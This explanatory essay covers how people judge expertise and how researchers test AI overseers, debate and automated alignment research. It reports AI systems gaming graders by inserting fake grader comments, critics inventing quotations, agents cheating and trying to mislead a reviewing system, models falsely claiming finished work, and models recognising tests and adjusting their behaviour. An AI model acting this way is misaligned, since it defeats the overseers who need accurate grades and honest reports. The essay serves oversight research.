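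Then everyone looked at their own test again. The strong students raised their estimates of how they compared with others. The weak students did not lower their estimates, even though they had just seen much better work than their own.

In 2002, Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller challenged this research's famous conclusion that the least able people misjudge themselves the most. They argued that the pattern arises largely because people's self-estimates are only loosely related to their scores and most people think they are above average. Suppose every student guesses that he beat 65% of the class. The bottom quarter will overestimate themselves by more than 50 points on average, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by more than 20, even though the weaker students have no less insight into their own ability than the stronger ones. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) analyzed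 intelligence tests taken by 929 people, using methods meant to avoid this problem, and found little sign that less able people misjudged themselves more.

The objection does not account for the whole effect. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested thousands of people on grammar and logic. Their statistical model fitted the results best when weaker performers were also assumed to be worse at telling whether they had answered correctly.

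The marking results are also largely unaffected, because they concern how well students judged other people's tests. They are close to what common sense would predict, since a student who thinks a wrong answer is right will mark it right on someone else's paper too. However, 36 students is a small sample, and the weak students' failure to revise their estimates would be more convincing if a larger study had repeated it.

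For the dam town, the weak students' 0.37 matters as much as their failure. It should have been near zero if only the competent could recognise competence. But these students knew some grammar, and most residents know no engineering, so the residents would probably do worse with inspection reports. In Kruger and Dunning's fourth study, a short lesson in logic helped weak students see how many problems they had got wrong. This suggests some training can help people judge work in a field better long before they become expert in it.

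### Whether people are gullible

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, argues that people cannot be very easy to fool. Speakers often gain by misleading others, so if listeners believed everything, they would regularly have lost by it and learned to stop listening, and communication would not have survived. They think humans therefore evolved ways of checking whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what the listener already believes. Even young children prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

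Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, defends this view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda and advertising persuade far fewer people than their critics fear, and that people reject good information more often than they accept bad. Strong evidence supports parts of this argument. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In advice experiments, people commonly move their own estimate only about a third of the way towards a stranger's.

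Participants in Sah and colleagues' first study moved 71% of the way toward the advice, but they had good reason to, because the researchers had told them that the advisers had seen full-body photographs. They were also vigilant when they could be, and turned against confident advisers who proved wrong.

People can only be vigilant if they have evidence to judge by, however. They are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner alone. Across more than 200 studies and reports, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) found an average success rate of 54%, barely better than chance. Mercier accepts that demeanour is a bad guide and says people mostly rely on the plausibility of a claim and the speaker's motives. But checking motives will not expose an honest inspector with poor judgement, and residents who know nothing about seepage have little knowledge against which to judge whether his report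 is plausible.

A vigilant town can also reject good advice, which Mercier thinks is the more common mistake. If the inspector orders an evacuation on a dry, sunny day, residents may stay home because the order conflicts with everything they can see, even though he is right.

### Which signs a pretender can fake

A sign is evidence of competence only if competent people show it more often than incompetent people do. Being hard to fake is not enough. Few people can change their face, for example, but an incompetent inspector may naturally look competent.

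| Sign | When it carries information about competence | What it costs a pretender |
|---|---|---|
| Competent face | No good evidence that it does | Nothing, if he already has one |
| Confidence | When people will soon see and remember his mistakes | Almost nothing if nobody checks |
| Professional standing | When separating experts from laypeople, more than when ranking experts | Years of work, or one gullible patron |
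| Fair hearing | Mostly when it is missing | Patience and good manners |
| Quality of his work | When the person judging it has some of the skill | Little before a novice, a great deal before an expert |

Several signs that are easy to produce may together be little better evidence of competence than one, just as copied reports add little to the original. The same coaching can teach an inspector to sound certain, listen politely and dress well.

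The town could instead test candidates on questions whose answers someone else knows. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished results and data from earlier cases or other places, and choosing questions like those the expert will face in the job. The town could test the inspector on readings from dams that engineers have since taken apart. Experts may dislike being tested, but only one of the 124 workshop participants refused to let the researchers use his or her answers.

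## How people test AI systems that supervise other AI systems

AI overseers are AI systems that monitor, grade or criticise the work of other AI systems. Researchers test them by asking for verdicts on cases whose right answers are already known, much as Burgman and colleagues suggested testing human experts. An AI overseer is in some ways easier to test than a dam inspector, because it can give thousands of verdicts in an afternoon and researchers can rerun it on the same cases under different conditions.

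### What AI overseers do

Some overseers monitor actions. For example, a company might let an AI agent run commands on its computers while another AI system reads each command and flags any that look dangerous. Other overseers grade answers. Developers often use these grades as rewards in training, so the model learns to produce more of whatever the overseer scores highly. Overseers can also write critiques that point out possible mistakes to a person or another AI system.

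Developers use AI to supervise other AI systems partly because there is too much output for people to read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI models for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Human grades are also expensive, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers usually collect them in advance, so the grades are for an earlier version of the model than the one in training.

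Some output is also too hard for people to judge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible dependency trap, in which people most want help from AI where human judgement is unreliable, but need human judgement to find out whether the help is reliable. To escape this trap, researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let a weaker judge, which may be a person or an older AI model, supervise a more capable AI system.

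### Scoring an overseer against known answers

To score an overseer, researchers need an independently established right answer for each case, called ground truth. They can use maths problems with known solutions or programs they can run, or they can plant violations themselves. They then count how many violations the overseer catches and how many sound actions it wrongly flags.

Suppose an overseer catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of sound actions. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, then 100,000 actions will give these results:

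| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 sound actions | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are correct. Someone who investigates the first twenty alarms has about a 40% chance of finding no violation, and might reasonably conclude that the overseer is useless. Yet if she investigated every alarm, she could find 95% of the violations by reading about 2% of the actions. The false alarms would do more harm if the overseer blocked every action it flagged, because it would stop about 21 sound actions for each violation.

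The same overseer would look much better in a test where half the cases were violations, because about 98% of its alarms would be correct even with the same error rates. So the share of correct alarms in a test is a poor guide to the share in real use unless violations are equally common in both.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. The overseer in the table is right about 98% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaging the two scores. The Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure, is 1 for a perfect overseer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It would be about 0.21 for the overseer in the table.

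All these scores are reliable only if the answer key is correct. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 actions as safe or unsafe, and 90% of their labels are right. A perfect overseer will disagree with the 100 wrong labels and score 90%. An overseer that copies every human error will score 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. One that is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the human ones, will agree with about 86% of the labels (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and appear the worst of the three.

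Researchers can partly correct for mistaken labels by re-examining cases where the overseer and the labels disagree. This would show that a perfect overseer was right, but it would not expose one that copies the labels, mistakes included, because it never disagrees with them. Researchers would also have to re-examine some cases where the two agree, using better evidence than the original labellers had.

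### When a model learns to exploit its grader

An overseer can also pass a test and then fail once another system is trained to get good grades from it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on hard maths problems, using grades from a weaker model as the reward, and kept the grader unchanged throughout. They knew the right answers but did not use them in this training, so they could measure how accurate the grades were.

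At first the model got better at maths. Then its accuracy fell while its grades kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. The model had started to insert comments written as if they came from the grader. About 90% of its answers contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The grader's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

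Testing the grader before training would have missed this, because the answers it wrongly graded highly did not exist yet. The model resembled the ignorant forecasters who choose forecasts to pass a known test, except that nobody had worked out its strategy in advance, and training favoured whatever received high grades. An overseer used in training therefore needs to be tested repeatedly on the current answers of the model being trained.

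### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one AI system tells a resident of the dam town that the seepage is harmless because it has not changed for ten years. A second system replies that the seepage doubled in March and cites the page of the logbook. The resident cannot assess the whole argument about the dam, but she can look at the page. Debate works well if disagreements usually lead to a claim the judge can check, and badly if a dishonest debater can keep the argument on points she cannot check.

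In many of debate's early successes, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Typically, they could read a story and quote from it, while the judge had to answer questions about it without seeing it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from supplying evidence rather than from helping the judge reason.

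One study tested debate without hidden information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after hearing only from the model that proposed them. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

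Debate helped in three of the pairings, raising the judges' average score on right and wrong solutions by about 14 to 16 percentage points, although one of the gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This is especially useful in training, where rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference. The critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often once they had a critique to read, and summarised the critique as if it were testimony. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, a confident adviser similarly made human participants less likely to check his accuracy.

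Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but these results suggest that before relying on a critic, developers could measure whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. The study tested only how well judges graded solutions, and did not use the grades to train a model.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained models this way. They added a critic that earned more reward the less the grader favoured the solution, and trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them. With the critic, the grader's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it was trained directly on the right answers. With a critic, its accuracy also stayed close to that peak instead of falling.

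The stability matters more than the two extra percentage points because developers who lack the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so do not know when to stop training. However, debate training also used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

The critic did not become trustworthy. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the grader. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Some versions of the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. When the grader was weaker still, the critic often invented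 quotations from the solution. The model's maths could improve anyway, because a correct solution was easier to defend than a wrong one. But such a critic could easily mislead a person who used its remarks to judge a particular solution.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that removes debate's incentive to win. Two models start with different answers, look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and may change their answers. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method assumes that the models are honest, while debate was meant to protect judges from dishonest models as well. A weak judge will usually accept whatever answer the models agree on, so it is unlikely to notice if they settle on a wrong one.

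### Human judges and debate

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

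Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief about the topic.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = .028, meaning a change at least this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). In a comparison group, where a single AI model argued for one assigned answer and took questions from the participant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

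This is encouraging, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. Participants chose between two statements, so random guessing would be right half the time, and the debate group began below that. If its members had guessed at random the second time, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which accounts for nearly nine of the sixteen points gained. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 right answers at first and 53 at the end. For a group of that size, the margin of error on the final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the final scores of the debate and comparison groups could also easily be due to chance.

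Another group read a debate and then answered a question on a related subtopic. Their accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think the benefit of the debate carried over to the subtopic, because this group ended up about as accurate as people who answered the debated question. But the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the study cannot show whether the benefit carried over.

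Combining individual judges' verdicts helped more than letting people discuss the debate with one another, which had no measurable benefit. When Carro and colleagues regrouped individual judges and gave more weight to the more confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.83% before the debate to 65.28% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

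AI judges had more varied results than the paper's title suggests:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the AI judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their judgments than people's. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, did much worse after reading both sides. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold particular beliefs, some of which were false, debate significantly improved the performance of two of the larger models but not the others. Anyone who wants to use an AI model as a judge should therefore test that particular model, because results from people or other models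 are not a reliable guide.

### What the human judges already knew

A person and an AI model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person cannot evaluate the model's answers. Suppose a woman takes a test with four options per question. She knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, so she gets about 40% right. A model gets 75% right and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the others, she will get 80% right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75). When the model improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 96%, only one percentage point more than the model gets alone.

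Recchia and colleagues think this partly explains a well-known success from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This fits the simpler explanation that people used their own knowledge where they had it and deferred to the model elsewhere. It does not show that questioning did harm, because people may have questioned the model longest when they were most confused.

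Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after questioning a model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by copying the model's initial answers every time.

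Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They were no more accurate overall than the others, but did better on questions the model had got wrong. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment should confirm it. A method that helps people catch errors could be useful even if it doesn't raise their average score, since a supervisor's main job is to catch errors.

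The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an AI's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for the AI.

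Researching the AI's answers also made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer usually contains several true claims even if its conclusion is false, and a reader who confirms those claims may come to trust the conclusion too. Participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

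Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI answers made the others less accurate, but reviewers who form their own opinion before they see an overseer's verdict would at least avoid this source of bias.

### When the gap in ability grows

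A method that works today may fail with stronger systems. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games: debating, finding hidden flaws in code, detecting deception in the party game Mafia, and playing a war game. They rated the players' abilities on a scale like the one used in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked best at any given gap in ability, but oversight succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system became stronger than its overseer.

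Recchia and colleagues describe debate results in which more capable judges were right more often, while stronger debaters made little difference to the judges' accuracy. Since the questions did not get harder, the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. A better test would make the questions harder as the debaters improved, because people will want to use stronger systems on harder problems.

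### When people defer to an AI verdict

An AI system's verdict often goes to a person who can overrule it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work with deliberately wrong scores, either too harsh or too lenient. Some experts were told that another person had given the score, and others that an AI system had.

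Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed scores labelled as coming from a human or from AI. They corrected lenient scores about equally often under either label, but were less likely to correct a harsh score if they thought it came from AI. As a result, the "grading fairness gap", a measure of how unfair the marks remained after the teachers' revisions, was 22% wider under the AI label. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge harsh AI scores.

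Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people see strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. If people treat AI overseers the same way, an overseer that wrongly flags many sound actions may seem careful rather than inaccurate, which would add to the advantage over-cautious supervisors already have. However, the AI in this experiment supposedly graded students, and nobody has shown that people respond the same way to a system that grades other AI systems.

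Research on AI advice is less directly relevant to overseers, because an adviser's recommendation is only one piece of evidence and nobody has to confirm or overturn it. This research also shows that people sometimes trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own observations, although the same faint shadow on an X-ray could mislead both them and the AI.

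Telling people that AI makes mistakes may help them notice some. In an experiment on AI advice, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that 93% of people who were warned later said they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, with no statistically significant difference. People who expect errors may also be more likely to say they saw some, so these answers do not show that the warning improved their judgement.

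### Explanations and checks

Showing people an AI system's reasoning lets them look for mistakes in it, but it can also mislead them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 study of fact-checking by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. This study, too, was about AI advice. An explanation may also leave out what led the system to its answer, so people may learn little from even a sound argument about how the system will judge the next case.

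Zhang and colleagues propose that people accept a claim only after it has passed enough small checks that they can carry out themselves. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI system responds. Some mathematical claims allow very powerful checks. Suppose an AI system says it has multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). The reviewer can generate a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by each matrix in turn, and compare the result with the claimed product multiplied by the same column. If the claimed product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. Ten such checks, each with a new random column, would miss an error less than once in 1,000 tries, and each check takes far less work than redoing the multiplication.

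Some false claims are much harder to catch with a few checks. Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements, but the schedule breaks one. A reviewer who checks ten requirements at random has only a 10% chance of finding the broken one. A few checks are enough only when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer does each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects a claim whenever a check seems to fail, a true claim may have only about a 60% chance of passing ten checks (0.95¹⁰). Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks keep both kinds of error acceptably low, but this requires an estimate of how often people make mistakes. Their simulations used only AI models, so that estimate would have to come from tests of human reviewers.

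## Whether trust earned on checkable tasks extends to uncheckable ones

Researchers test AI overseers on questions with known answers. But developers most need overseers for questions that nobody can answer independently, since people could check an overseer's verdicts on other questions themselves. They hope that an overseer that does well on checkable questions will also do well on uncheckable ones.

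### What the inference assumes

Suppose an AI overseer reviews safety reports that other AI systems have written about dams. Engineers test it on 1,000 reports about dams they have since taken apart, and it is right 95% of the time. The state then wants to use it for a new type of dam that nobody has ever dismantled. The argument for trusting it runs as follows:

1. The overseer is usually right on questions whose answers people know.
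2. The new questions are similar enough that the same skill will make it right on those too.
3. It behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
4. It does not tend to make the same mistakes as the systems it checks.
5. Therefore, people can rely on it to catch those systems' mistakes on the new questions.

The engineers' test directly supports only the first step. Suppose 80% of the overseer's work is checkable, and it gets exactly 95% of that part right. Its accuracy across all its work could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how it does on the other 20%. Testing it on another 10,000 old reports would not narrow this range. For the same reason, the dam inspector's record of predicting seepage was weak evidence about great floods.

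### Judging the process as well as the answer

Much of the debate is about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some researchers want AI systems to do most of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of doing this safely, partly because people can judge the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. For example, a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by finding out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

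Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same story would be weaker evidence.

One way to study an AI system's process is to measure how its performance changes as tasks get harder. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train the system on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3. If it scores 95% at level 1 and 90% at level 2, they might guess that it would score 85% at level 3. But level 3 may require an ability that the easier problems never tested.

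This method also fails if the system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims and behaves well to mislead the people studying it. Carlsmith hopes that tools for examining a system's internal workings will help detect scheming, but he accepts that some systems might fool those tools too.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or proof than about research they can judge only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. People have a good record of judging work in biology and mathematics. He therefore suggests automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. He also aims only for research as good as that of top human experts, which should be easier to judge than superhuman work.

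Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) proposes that people hand over the work to AI in stages. In the discussion below the post, Clymer imagines an AI system that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it create and check an imitation of the same researcher working for six months, which then creates one that works for a year, and so on. The people who began the process have to trust the first imitation, and each imitation has to judge a successor only somewhat more capable than itself, so the people never have to judge decades of research.

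But small risks can add up. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. If each doubling had an independent 95% chance of producing a faithful successor, all seven would succeed only about 70% of the time. Clymer accepts that errors might compound, but he expects faithful imitations to look for and correct them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI system to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, where the judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI system trained on the judges' choices would also learn to reassure them.

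Clymer replied that he did not expect developers to use the imitation scheme, which he had chosen because it was easy to discuss. He expected them to train AI systems mainly on tasks with known answers and add some scalable oversight at the end. Another commenter pointed out that this plan works only if good performance on verifiable tasks carries over to a problem whose answer nobody can easily verify. Working in stages makes each step of that inference smaller but does not remove the need for it.

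### What automated researchers have achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, tested automation on problems that are relatively easy to measure. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and making claims that a source does not support.

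Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The agent then spent up to 48 hours trying to improve those scores. For each fault, Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark from the agents.

The best methods improved the models' scores on all ten hidden benchmarks and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, depending on the fault.

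This is good evidence that improvements can carry over to tests the agents have not seen. But the improvements did not carry over when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, which suggests that the variety of the checkable tasks matters. The hidden benchmarks were also checkable, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that nobody can score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

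Anthropic also compared the agents with people. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The 28 researchers in the whole study also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault.

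Another experiment tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same simulated conversations used for the final score, so 65% may overstate how well its solution would do elsewhere.

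Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model is bad at recognising. Anthropic thinks the monitoring caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

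### Why reviewers may miss the errors

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in the world.

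Reviewers may find errors harder to catch in research done by AI systems than in research done by people, for four main reasons. First, training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. Second, AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming, and a reviewer might not think to look at the name. Third, some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Fourth, AI systems that share training data and methods may produce studies with the same flaws.

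Shared flaws can mislead people even when each study is otherwise sound. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new model is safe, and all rely on the same assumption. Together they make danger extremely unlikely if the assumption is true, but they are worthless if it is false. If there is a 10% chance that it is false, someone who started with even odds should still think there is about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous (0.1 × 0.5). An eleventh study based on the same assumption would hardly change that.

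In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment research, a company could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it does not show how often people miss errors in AI research or whether they miss more there than in human research. It does report that current models misbehave on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people knew these tasks were impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The DeepMind experiment, in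 which a model learned to exploit its grader, is better evidence for their point about training.

Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how much experiments can settle. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people judge fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues think even experimental work involves many hard judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how far the results apply outside the test. If they are right, automating the experiments would give people more results to interpret but no better way to interpret them.

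One proposal is to study whether trust extends to uncheckable tasks by using tasks that specialists can grade but other people cannot. For example, researchers could hide errors in scientific papers and see how many of the errors non-specialists catch with AI help. That would be a useful test, although a problem too hard for novices may differ from one too hard for everyone.

### When models make the same mistakes

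An overseer can be very accurate and still miss most of another model's errors. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A measure called error consistency shows how far they exceed this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two systems are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, and both wrong on 1%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5 (0.09 ÷ 0.18), and they are both wrong on 5.5%. If one oversees the other, it will then be wrong on 55% of the questions that the other gets wrong, even though it is right on 90% overall.

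Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for whether models gave the same wrong answer and how likely each model rated it. They used it to compare 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

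All nine AI judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to answers from models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown that similarity correlates with the bias, not that it causes it. The models it tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer, so choosing an overseer from a different company should help somewhat.

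Adding more overseers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. They estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues made, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis did not account for the judges' shared errors.

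One recommendation is to measure the judges' shared errors on a small set of trusted examples and correct for them. This works well where trusted examples exist. On uncheckable tasks, people would have to assume that the judges' errors overlap as much as they do on the examples.

Different kinds of overseers may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria, and found that their errors were correlated too. Some of this correlation may come from the human graders who supplied the answer key, since they sometimes disagreed and may have followed conventions they never wrote down. When two AI judges disagree with an answer key in the same way, they may share a mistake, or the key may be wrong.

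### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

People behave differently when they know someone is watching, and AI systems may too. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 5% of bad work in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of tests and makes no mistakes on those. Testers will measure an error rate of 1%, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in this incorrect figure.

*Loss of Oversight*, written by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the AI Security Institute, examines this and other threats, drawing on published research and interviews with 25 experts. It concludes that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to disappear unless developers act to preserve them. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports that existing methods still largely work, but the most advanced models are increasingly able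 to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about how much can be learned from tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, and about whether a model trained to be honest will stay honest in real use.

Tests can also fail because they leave out the situations that matter. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment of that severity. It has since added tests for the same behaviour. The case shows that a model can pass a company's checks and then behave badly in ways the company did not expect, though it does not show that the models recognised the earlier tests and hid anything.

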